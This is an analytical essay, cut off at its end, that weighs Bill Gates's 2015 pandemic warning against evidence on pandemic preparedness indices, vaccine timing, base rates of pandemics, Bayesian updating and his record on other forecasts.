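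Doctors tried plasma again on COVID-19, this time in very large trials. In the British RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, 24% of each group died within 28 days. Plasma did better when it was given early and contained plenty of antibodies. In a trial of about 1,200 American outpatients, it roughly halved hospital admissions, from 6.3% to 2.9%, but by then there were vaccines and more convenient drugs. The suggestion to use plasma therefore had some merit for protecting people who had recently caught the virus, but plasma failed as a treatment for the very ill.

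Gates also named adeno-associated virus as a breakthrough that "could work very, very quickly". Researchers use this small, harmless virus to carry genes into cells, and he was probably thinking of using it to make the body produce antibodies directly. None of the widely used COVID-19 vaccines relied on it. They used messenger RNA, killed virus, viral proteins or adenoviruses, which are different viruses despite the similar name. Gates did favour a technology that later succeeded when, in his 2017 Munich speech, he described vaccines that give the body's own cells genetic instructions. The messenger RNA vaccines work this way, and his foundation invested in BioNTech in 2019.

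### Whether better-prepared countries lost fewer people

If preparation works, countries that had prepared should have lost fewer people than similar countries that had not. Researchers could test this with the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security charity in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. According to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, the index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 140 questions in six categories. The United States came first and Britain second.

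Early results did not show that preparedness reduced deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared preparedness scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to July 2020 and found that better-prepared countries reported somewhat more deaths, though the correlation was weak. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cites the United States, where the COVID-19 death rate was more than twice the global average. Vietnam, Uruguay and Norway all ranked lower on preparedness than the United States but fared better.

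Reported deaths are a bad measure of whether preparation helped, however. Countries with good laboratories and death registration score well on the index and also count more of their dead. Rich countries score well too, and they have older populations, whom COVID-19 was much more likely to kill. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* that problems like these produced most of the apparent link between higher scores and more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the link also reversed over time in the larger EU countries and Britain, where higher scores went with more deaths per person early on (a correlation of 0.52) but fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

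Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for all this. They used modelled estimates of infections and deaths, which allow for undercounting, for 177 countries up to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. Using regressions, they estimated what each number would have been if every country had the same income, altitude, winter season, age structure, obesity rate and so on. They then compared the adjusted numbers with 12 measures of preparedness, including the index and its parts. None of the measures had a meaningful association with either outcome.

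Trust, which was not on Gates's list, was linked to fewer infections. In the model, infections worldwide would have been 40.3% lower (range 24.3 to 51.4%) if every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark. For trust in government, the reduction was 12.9%. These estimates assume that trust itself causes the difference. Bollyky and colleagues note that places where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, so the link may partly reflect those problems. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Still, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports a similar link between trust and deaths within one country, which removes at least some of the differences between nations.

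A reanalysis the next year came to the opposite conclusion about preparedness. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, took excess deaths for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021 and divided them by the number each country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate × people in that group)

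A ratio above 1 means a country did worse than the United States, given its age structure. The index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths before the age correction (0.11) and a clearly negative one after it (−0.39). After adjusting for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79. The United States was still an outlier, since it ranked first on the index but had only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

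*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how corrections change the estimate for deaths 300 days after each country's first case. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths, but with 7% fewer deaths after correcting for missing deaths, and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. The first two results are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and the third is only just distinguishable.

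The reanalysis has a serious problem, which Ledesma and colleagues report themselves. They used estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but when they repeated the work with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, the link between the index and deaths disappeared. They point out that those two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which could reintroduce the undercounting. But for many poor countries any estimate of excess deaths is largely a prediction, so a result that depends on which estimates are used is not firm.

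The other difficulty is national income, which members of Bollyky's team argued in 2024 that studies of this kind must account for properly. A later study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, *The Global Health Security Index*, controlled for income and corruption and found that the index predicted deaths, but only for countries that are not islands. Among those, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Islands had far fewer deaths whatever their score, an average of 59 per 100,000 against 193 elsewhere. This was probably because they could close their borders, which Gates didn't mention either.

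In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly records, to avoid relying on predicted deaths. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was much weaker when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the preparedness index mainly reflects how rich and well run a country is. This weakens the case for preparedness but doesn't refute it, because splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

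The overall score is a rough test of what Gates asked for, because it includes things like farm antibiotics and treaty commitments. The paper by Ledesma and colleagues also has results for separate items, some of which are close to his requests. The table shows the change in the mortality ratio for each five extra points on an item, after adjusting for income. A negative number means fewer deaths, and a range that includes zero means the link could be due to chance. The last row is for comparison.

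| Gates's request | Closest item in the index | Change in mortality ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong health systems | Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.10 | −0.20 to −0.00 |
| Medical reserve corps | Plans for deploying medicines and staff | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Medics paired with the military | Links between health and security authorities | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
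| Germ games | Exercising response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Vaccine and diagnostic research | Capacity to test and approve new treatments and vaccines | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| (none) | Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |

All six effects are in the direction Gates would hope for, but only the first has a range that excludes zero, and only barely. Government effectiveness has the largest effect. These results come from the Seattle data, which are the most favourable to him.

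Four of the five requests may still have been useful. Few countries had a real reserve corps, so the comparison is mostly between countries with a small one and countries with none. The table also can't properly measure the effect of the last request, which was for research. A vaccine developed in Mainz can also benefit people in Peru, so research that saves millions of lives may leave no difference between the countries that paid for it and those that did not.

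Gates's foundation was involved on both sides of this dispute. It helped fund Bollyky's study, which had a null result. The first author of the 2023 reanalysis was at Brown University, but several co-authors worked for the foundation or for NTI, which co-produces the index. NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* describes the pandemic as clearly less deadly in countries that rank high on the index. A reader may reasonably be more suspicious of the reanalysis than of Bollyky's study, since NTI had an interest in defending its own index.

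### What the inquiries found

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO had set up at the request of its member states, concluded that the pandemic had been preventable. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who was president of Liberia during the Ebola epidemic, chaired the panel. It found that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did, and that most governments waited after the declaration to see what would happen, which made February a "lost month". The panel also counted 16 earlier reports since the 2009 influenza pandemic that had recommended better preparation, and found that governments had not carried out most of the recommendations.

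Britain's public inquiry is more useful for judging Gates's advice, because it examined a country that was near the top of every ranking and believed it was ready. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) calls that belief "dangerously mistaken". The country had prepared for influenza. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and had never been properly tested. Ministers abandoned it when the virus came, and officials were improvising by March. The country also had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could be scaled up for a major outbreak.

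Together these findings settle the readiness claim in Gates's favour, but they give much less support to the remedy claim. An inquiry into what happened without a remedy can't show what would have happened with it. The usual mistake is to conclude from Britain's lack of a test-and-trace system that the preparation Gates asked for in 2015 would have worked. Britain had done some of what he recommended, including a large germ game, and still did badly.

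To show that a remedy would have reduced the harm, the evidence has to include someone who had it, as South Korea had tests. A list of missing masks, however long, doesn't show that having them would have helped. A single badly governed response is also weak evidence of what preparation does on average, though people often cite the United States, which ranked first on the index and was hit hard, as proof that preparation is pointless.

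The inquiry's most quoted number does not support Gates, though it can seem to. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling in which a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) puts that at 48% of the first wave's deaths. To act a week sooner, ministers needed to grasp how fast the virus was spreading, but they did not need a reserve corps or a new vaccine. The inquiry thinks that misplaced confidence in the country's preparations helped to slow them down. Better testing would have shown them the danger earlier, so Gates's list has some relevance here, but it contains nothing about how governments make decisions.

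### How many lives a faster vaccine would have saved

Vaccine research is the request whose potential effect is easiest to estimate. The first step is to estimate how many lives the actual vaccines saved. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modeled the spread of the virus in 185 countries, fitted the model to reported deaths, and ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, or 19.8 million when they fitted the model to excess deaths instead.

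These estimates are high because the model assumes that, without vaccines, countries would still have reopened more or less as they did, and the virus would have spread among people with no protection. People would probably have been more careful, and governments slower to lift restrictions. In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford and three Italian colleagues published a much lower estimate of 2.5 million deaths prevented by late 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. They multiplied the number of people vaccinated by estimates of how likely each age group was to catch the virus and die, and of how well the vaccines prevented death. Because this method doesn't simulate the spread of the virus, it avoids the unrealistic assumption about reopening, but it largely leaves out people who escaped infection because someone else was vaccinated.

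CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus, which for COVID-19 would have meant about 20 April 2020 instead of early December. A 2024 modelling study by several of the researchers who produced the 14.4 million figure estimated that meeting this target would have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths, most of them in lower-middle-income countries, or 11 million if there had also been more factories and better means of delivery. Preventing 8.3 million deaths would have cut WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths by 38%.

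Nobody seems to have published a 100-day estimate on the more sceptical assumptions, but a crude one is possible. The sceptical figure for lives saved is about an eighth of the 19.8 million from the Imperial College model. If the benefit of an earlier vaccine shrinks in the same proportion, it comes to:

8.3 million × (2.5 ÷ 19.8) ≈ 1.0 million deaths

That is about 5% of the total, and it is probably too low, because Ioannidis and colleagues found that most of the benefit went to people who had their first dose before they ever caught the virus, and in April 2020 that was almost everyone. An earlier vaccine could therefore plausibly have saved anywhere from somewhat over one million lives to more than eight million. "Dramatically less" fairly describes the effect on deaths at the top of that range but is a stretch at the bottom, though a million deaths is still a great many. An earlier vaccine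 would also have spared people months of lockdowns and closed schools, which the word "suffering" surely covers.

More research money before 2020 would not automatically have produced that vaccine. Moderna gave its first trial volunteer a dose on 16 March 2020, 65 days after the genome came out, so design was already fast. Most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 44,000 people and then had to wait for enough of them to fall ill. To authorise a vaccine by April, regulators would have had to accept far less evidence than they did, or rely on a closely related vaccine that had already been thoroughly tested. A finished SARS or MERS vaccine might have served, which is the best argument that following Gates's fifth request more fully would have saved many lives. Companies would also have needed factories ready, which Gates did not ask for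 in the talk.

People also have to get the doses. Watson's team estimated that about 600,000 more deaths could have been avoided in 2021 if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of that year. Many poor countries missed the target because rich ones had bought up the early supply. Where supply was plentiful, the limit was how many people were willing to be vaccinated. Bollyky and colleagues found that, among middle-income and high-income countries, vaccination rates were higher where people trusted their government and one another.

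## Working out how much trust one correct warning earns

Gates's correct pandemic warning is only a modest reason to trust his next one more, because severe pandemics are not very rare and many people had warned of one before he did. With plausible but made-up numbers, the correct warning raises the chance that he is a good judge of such dangers from 25% to 40%. Most of his other dated predictions came true late or not at all, though he deserves some extra credit for naming in detail what the world lacked.

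A correct warning counts for more when the event was improbable and few others saw it coming. Correctly predicting snow in London in June shows skill that correctly predicting rain there next month does not. But if every other forecaster also predicted the snow, the forecaster may only have repeated what the others said.

### How often severe pandemics happen

The starting point is the base rate, or how often this kind of event has happened. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured each epidemic's intensity (deaths per year as a share of the world's population) and calculated how likely an epidemic is to reach a given intensity once it starts. They then combined this with the number of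 epidemics that started each year from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 comes about once in 59 years, or 1.7% a year, and one as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years.

If the chance is the same every year, and one year doesn't affect the next, an annual rate converts to a longer period like this:

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − annual chance)ⁿ

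At 2% a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over five years, the gap between Gates's talk and the pandemic, it is about 10%.

The best-known number from Marani and colleagues is a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19. It is easy to misread because they calculated it for a 100-year life and a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was, their guess at what it might have been without lockdowns and other measures. For COVID-19 as it happened, the same formula gives 82%.

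Computer simulations give somewhat higher rates. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3% a year, or 18 to 26% over ten years. The team came from Metabiota, a company that models epidemic risk. In 2021, Devex reported slightly higher figures from Metabiota, 22 to 28% over ten years. Another company, Airfinity, estimated 27.5% by 2033, according to Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic*. Firms that sell risk forecasts have some incentive to report high numbers, and Madhav's team has kept most of its model private, but the academic estimate is not far below theirs.

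Gates's threshold in the talk was ten million deaths, which a pandemic can pass without being as deadly as COVID-19. Madhav and colleagues estimate the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million or more at 4.2% a year, 35% over ten years and 66% over 25. If their model is right, a pandemic of that size was more likely than not over "the next few decades", the period Gates spoke of.

Gates's own recent estimate is similar. Dyos (2025), in *Bill Gates says the odds of another pandemic*, quotes him putting the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at 10 to 15%, or roughly 2.6 to 4% a year. He didn't say how deadly a pandemic would have to be to count.

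All of these estimates date from after COVID-19, and hindsight may have raised some of them. In 2017 the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers put the average toll of influenza pandemics at 720,000 deaths a year. Madhav and colleagues, including Jamison, later put it at 1.6 million. The pandemic was somewhat more surprising by the figures available when Gates spoke than it looks now, so he should get a little more credit for his warning.

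### Who else warned before 2020

Gates joined a long line of people who had been saying much the same thing, and others followed him:

- 1994: the journalist Laurie Garrett published *The Coming Plague*, a long book on new infections and the world's neglect of public health.
- 2005: Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the world was unprepared for an influenza pandemic.
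- 2006: Larry Brilliant, who had worked on the eradication of smallpox, used a TED talk to ask for a worldwide early-warning system for pandemics.
- 2008: the US National Intelligence Council, in *Global Trends 2025*, described a pandemic of a new respiratory disease that might well start in China or Southeast Asia. It thought bird flu the likeliest cause but also named the SARS coronavirus.
- December 2014: President Obama said that a deadly airborne disease would probably come, and that money spent on preparing would pay off if a new flu appeared "five years from now or a decade from now".
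- 2018: WHO added "Disease X", a stand-in for an unknown germ, to its list of research priorities.
- January 2019: the US intelligence agencies told Congress that the world remained vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak.
- September 2019: the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

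This selection leaves out most of the 16 reports that the Independent Panel counted. In her review of Sonia Shah's book *Pandemic*, Nuzzo (2016) noted that several other books had already covered the origins of pandemics. Gates did not claim to be alone either. In Rev's transcript, he cites the World Bank's estimate of the damage and an American exercise from 2001.

Obama's remark is the closest match. He made it less than four months before Gates's talk, and he mentioned five years, which Gates never did. A clip of it also circulated in 2020, but it has never been as famous as the TED talk. There were so many warnings over 25 years that people would have had a recent one to rediscover whenever the pandemic came.

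### Updating by Bayes' rule

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much one correct warning should change their mind. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for Gates.

Suppose there are two kinds of warner. A discerning one warns of a severe pandemic only when the risk over the next ten years is 36%, twice the ordinary level. An undiscerning one warns at any old time, so the risk is just the ordinary 18%. Before 2020 a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that Gates is discerning. Then the pandemic arrives:

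chance he is discerning = (0.25 × 0.36) ÷ (0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.18) = 0.40

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the event was if Gates is discerning than if he is not. Here it is 36 ÷ 18, or 2, so trust rises from 25% to 40%. A listener who started at 10% would end at 18%, and one who started at 50% would end at 67%. If ten years had passed without a severe pandemic, few people would have done the same calculation, but it would have lowered trust from 25% to 21%.

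The 15-point increase in trust changes the response to the next warning very little. A discerning warner's alarm means that the risk is double the usual level, while an undiscerning warner's alarm leaves the estimate unchanged. A listener who hears a warning should therefore multiply the usual risk by 1.25 if trust is 25%, and by 1.4 if it is 40%. The correct warning thus raises the listener's estimate after the next one by 12%, assuming Gates is as good a judge of the new subject as of the old one.

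The result depends on how likely the event was anyway and how much better than chance a discerning warner is. The table varies both, always starting from 25% trust.

| Case | Risk when an undiscerning warner speaks | Risk when a discerning warner speaks | Likelihood ratio | Trust after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 18% | 36% | 2.0 | 40% |
| Discerning warners are far better | 18% | 72% | 4.0 | 57% |
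| Discerning warners are barely better | 18% | 20% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Ten million deaths within ten years | 35% | 50% | 1.4 | 32% |
| Ten million deaths within 25 years | 66% | 80% | 1.2 | 29% |
| A pandemic as intense as 1918, within ten years | 2.5% | 25% | 10 | 77% |

The ratio can be no higher than 1 divided by the event's base rate, even for a perfect warner who speaks only when disaster is certain. That maximum falls as events become more common, from 5.6 for an event with an 18% chance to 1.5 for one with a 66% chance. So if the right base rate for Gates's claim is 66%, his correct warning could raise trust from 25% to at most 34%.

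The ratio is also close to 1 for a person who repeats a warning every year, because the timing then carries almost no information. Gates warned of a pandemic in 2015, in Munich in 2017, and on other occasions before 2020, and any of these warnings would have looked prophetic.

Many people had warned of a pandemic before Gates did, so he may have been passing on what epidemiologists had told him. If so, the pandemic is evidence that they were right and that he was sensible to listen. But he would have given the same talk whether he had worked out the danger himself or simply believed the experts, so the pandemic can't show which he did.

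### Gates's other predictions

Several correct forecasts can earn more trust than one. In the example, three independent correct forecasts would raise trust from 25% to 73%. But it is hard to choose which forecasts to count without looking at how they turned out.

There are good models for this. Cold Takes describes how the research group Arb gathered 475 files of non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and scored every prediction it could find in them. Open Philanthropy describes a panel of eight experts who rated 100 old technology forecasts. Nobody seems to have done anything similar for Gates.

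*Our Big Bet for the Future* (Gates and Gates, 2015), the annual letter that Bill and Melinda Gates published two months before the TED talk, is the closest thing to a ready-made set of predictions. They could not have known which of them would come true. The table includes the letter's forecasts on polio and child deaths. It also includes what Bill Gates told reporters in 2004 about email spam, in the month of the letter about polio, in 2020 and 2021 about the end of COVID-19, and in 2025 about the next pandemic. These additions are not a random sample. The spam forecast is famous because it failed, and reporters asked him about COVID-19 partly because he had been right before.

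| Made | Prediction | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Spam will be solved | 2006 | Spam still made up most email | Miss |
| 2015 | Polio will be out of Africa | 2015 | Nigeria found new cases in 2016; Africa became officially free of wild polio in 2020 | Near miss |
| 2015 | The world will be officially free of polio | 2018, or a year or two later | The virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan | Miss |
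| 2015 | One child in 40 will die before age five, down from one in 20 | 2030 | About one in 27 in 2023 | Open, behind schedule |
| 2020 | A COVID-19 vaccine will be in mass production | End of 2021 | Vaccination began in December 2020 | Hit |
| 2020 | Rich countries will largely have ended the pandemic | End of 2021 | The Omicron variant caused a deadly wave that winter | Miss |
| 2020 | The world will have ended it too | End of 2022 | WHO lifted the international emergency in May 2023 | Near miss |
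| 2025 | 10–15% chance of a natural pandemic | January 2029 | – | Open |

Polio is the most telling miss, because Gates had spent years and a fortune on it. *In next 15 years, Gates Foundation sees big jump for poor* (Anna, 2015) reported his forecast that polio would officially end in 2018 "or within one or two years of that". The rules allowed no date earlier than 2018, since certification takes three years without a case. *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (Xinhua, 2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October, compared with 21 in all of 2025. *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Pakistan hopes to be free of polio by 2029–30, which would require it to stop transmission by early 2027.

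Child deaths are also going the wrong way. In his January 2026 letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), Gates wrote that they rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. He blamed cuts in aid from rich countries. That is a fair explanation, but a forecast that depends on continued aid is partly a forecast about politics. Gates's other promises, such as an Africa that can feed itself and 2 billion more people banking by phone, also have a 2030 deadline.

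Gates was right about the science of COVID-19 but too optimistic about when the pandemic would end. In August 2020 he forecast that an effective vaccine would be in mass production by the end of 2021 (Heo, *Bill Gates*), and it came a year sooner. He also told *Wired* that month that the rich world should "largely be able to end this thing" by the end of 2021 (quoted in BGR), and Yang (2020) reported the same forecast for the United States. But in early 2022 more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease. His date for the rest of the world, the end of 2022, was only a few months early. He repeated that date in March 2021, saying he expected the world to be "basically completely back to normal" by then (WPA News, 2021).

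Gates's score depends on which report a reader finds. The Economist's *The covid-19 pandemic will be over by the end of 2021* came out the same month as the *Wired* interview, and its headline drops the distinction between rich and poor countries. Scoring Gates by that headline would make his error look a year larger than it was. The article also includes a rarely mentioned forecast that millions more would die, most of them because of strained health systems and economies rather than the virus itself. Millions did die, but the virus itself probably killed most of them. Madhav and colleagues estimate that about 11 to 12 million of WHO's 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 were direct deaths from COVID-19.

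The verdict on Gates's spam prediction also depends on its wording. CBS News' *Gates* quotes him telling an audience at Davos in January 2004, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." A Microsoft spokesman gave Datamation a softer version, in which spam would be "almost an afterthought". CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* checked the original claim when it fell due and cited an industry expert who called it wrong. Microsoft later reported that spam was 97% of all email, as Cluley pointed out in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*. The softer version has held up better, since filters now hide most spam from the people it is meant for. Besides filters, Gates expected senders to pay a kind of digital postage, according to nfk in *Bill Gates Forecasts Victory Over Spam*, but that never caught on.

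Gates's overall record in computing is much better than this one forecast. Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored the predictions of well-known futurists and found that only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's were accurate. Luu also read memos that Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s, which were released through the legal case against the company. The memos gave too few dates to be scored in the same way, but Luu thought their picture of the future was uncannily accurate. The executives expected, for instance, that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. However, Luu chose these memos from memory, knowing that they had turned out well, and Gates was only one of the writers. Gates also made a bad mistake in his own field in 1987, when he expected OS/2, a system that Microsoft was building with IBM and later abandoned, to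 become the most important operating system ever.

In all the misses in the table, Gates expected progress to come sooner than it did. This could be a reason to trust his 2026 warning, since he shows no obvious habit of exaggerating danger. But it could also mean that he overestimates how quickly technology gets results, in which case he would also expect terrorists to get results from AI too soon. We can't tell from the table which reading is right, because a philanthropist mostly makes hopeful predictions and only a few of Gates's gloomy ones have dates.

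### Why people remember the hits

By August 2020, *Wired* was calling Gates "an early Cassandra", after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. RealClearPolicy's *Bill Gates* (2020) reproduces the passage, which adds that he had become one of the most credible figures of the pandemic. The passage introduces the interview in which he said that rich countries could largely end the pandemic by the end of 2021. His correct 2015 warning made him worth interviewing, but hardly anyone went back to check the new forecast.

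Memory can also distort how people judge a past warning. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. People who watch the TED talk today know that a pandemic followed, so it is hard for them to hear it as the 2015 audience did.

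When many people issue warnings, some will also be right by chance. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader commenting on The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and use each one to forecast an economic crash there. A few of the blogs would be right, but nobody should call him a genius for it. If 100 people with no special insight each warn of a different disaster with an 18% chance of happening, about 18 of them will be right, and the public will hear about those 18. A correct warning is therefore almost no evidence of insight if we noticed the person only because the warning came true.

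Gates was famous long before 2015, so he is not one of those 18. In his case the selection works on his statements instead. People share the talk about viruses and forget the one about spam. (It can go the other way. The line that 640 kilobytes of memory "ought to be enough for anybody" still follows him around, though he denies it and nobody has found a source.)

A writer who calls Gates prescient and mentions only the TED talk has probably mistaken one famous correct forecast for a track record. Judging his record requires knowing how many forecasts he made over the same years and how the others turned out.

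### Clarke and Eddy's test

Another approach is to examine the warning itself. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who had also worked on the National Security Council, tried this in their book *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts who had predicted disasters but been ignored, including Ivor van Heerden, who said the levees of New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. From these cases they built a checklist, the Cassandra Coefficient, which covers the warning, the people who have to act on it, the person who gives it and that person's critics.

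Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors in Clarke and Eddy's checklist. They include "initial occurrence syndrome", where people dismiss a danger because it has never happened before, and diffusion of responsibility, where no official is clearly responsible for the danger. Other factors are decision makers who lack the expertise to follow the data and warners with an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy give no formula for combining the factors, so the analyst must judge how to weigh them. Clarke also looks for a warner who invites criticism. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that Cassandras hand their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

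Gates's 2015 talk partly fits the checklist. Responsibility for epidemics was diffuse, which was his main complaint, and experts in the field agreed with him. But he was an unusual Cassandra, because he was one of the most famous people in the world and governments listened to him respectfully before failing to act. The danger also had a precedent in 1918, which he cited himself.

The checklist has a more basic weakness because Clarke and Eddy began mostly with warnings that came true. They can describe what an ignored but correct warning looks like, but not how many false alarms look the same. Many of the factors, such as an off-putting manner, explain why people ignore a warning but have no bearing on whether it is right. Bayesian Investor complains in *Book review* (2018) that only small portions of the book deal with how to recognise a valuable warning. The reviewer grants that Clarke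 and Eddy are better than average at picking warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how they do it.

Clarke and Eddy treat the objection "It has never happened before" as a bias that leads people to dismiss true warnings. Sometimes it is, but a long history without an event is also evidence that the event is rare. The checklist helps a reader notice a lazy dismissal, but is of little use for estimating how likely the danger is. The second half of the book applies it to seven future threats, including pandemics, artificial intelligence and genetic modification, so Clarke and Eddy can also claim to have correctly warned of a pandemic.

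### Tetlock's findings on experts

Unlike Clarke and Eddy, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts before anyone knew the results. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades gathering tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Those who explained everything by one big idea did worst, and experts in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

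Starting in 2011, Tetlock helped run a forecasting tournament, funded by an American intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. A small group, whom he called superforecasters, did well year after year, so forecasting skill does exist. They tended to start with base rates, revise their estimates often and in small steps, and keep track of their mistakes.

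Scoring them required a probability and a deadline for every question. In its simplest form, the score that Tetlock used is:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecast in 2015 of a 36% chance of a severe pandemic within ten years would score 0.41, and a forecast of 18% would score 0.67. Gates gave no probability in his talk, so it can't be scored. His January 2025 estimate can be. If we take the middle of his range, 12.5%, he will score about 0.02 if there is no natural pandemic by January 2029 and 0.77 if there is. Even that score will show little on its own, because an event with a one-in-eight chance does sometimes happen.

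Tetlock's first study gives reason to doubt a celebrity with strong opinions, but it may not apply well to Gates on disease, because many of its experts were answering questions outside their specialities. Luu, who graded the futurists before reading other people's evaluations, found that accurate predictors had deep knowledge of their subject and learned from their errors. By 2015 Gates had been funding work on infectious disease for about 15 years. He told his audience that year that he had followed Ebola with the tools his staff used to track polio, although he has been wrong in forecasting polio itself.

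### The case for giving Gates extra credit

The calculation with a ratio of 2 is based only on Gates's statement in the talk that a pandemic might come. He also listed what the world lacked, and in 2020 governments were short of tests, trained staff and reliable data. Someone who names several specific gaps and is right about most of them has given more evidence of understanding than someone who is right about a single yes-or-no question. Luu makes a similar point about the programmer Steve Yegge, whose predictions often came true for the reasons he gave, which is harder to do by luck than winning a run of coin tosses.

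If a discerning warner would be twice as likely as an undiscerning one to identify the right gaps, the likelihood ratio doubles to 4, and trust rises to 57% instead of 40%. Doubling seems about the most that Gates can claim, because he was describing failures that the Ebola epidemic had just exposed, and other people who looked closely at the epidemic saw them too. Spotting an existing gap is also easier than forecasting an event. The extra trust therefore applies mainly to his judgment of readiness, and less to his ability to tell which disaster will come next.

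He also backed his words with money, whereas most people who warned of a pandemic stood to lose none if they were wrong. The foundation committed $50 million to the Ebola response in 2014, and in 2017 it helped found CEPI, the vaccine fund. Spending before a pandemic is better evidence than spending after it starts, so the more than $350 million that the foundation had pledged to COVID-19 research by August 2020, according to Yang, shouldn't count here.

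Gates's spending shows that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right. The $50 million is about 0.1% of his foundation's $42 billion. He has put billions of dollars into fighting polio and was still wrong about when it would end.

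## Checking whether a record on natural outbreaks carries over to deliberate attacks

Only part of Gates's record carries over. In 2015 he understood how a contagious disease spreads and how badly governments would cope with one, and both would matter just as much in a deliberate release. But his January 2026 warning depends mostly on whether a small group could make a biological weapon and would want to, and COVID-19 provided no evidence on either question. The few groups that have tried mostly failed, and experts disagree about how many of their difficulties AI could remove.

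### What the two warnings have in common

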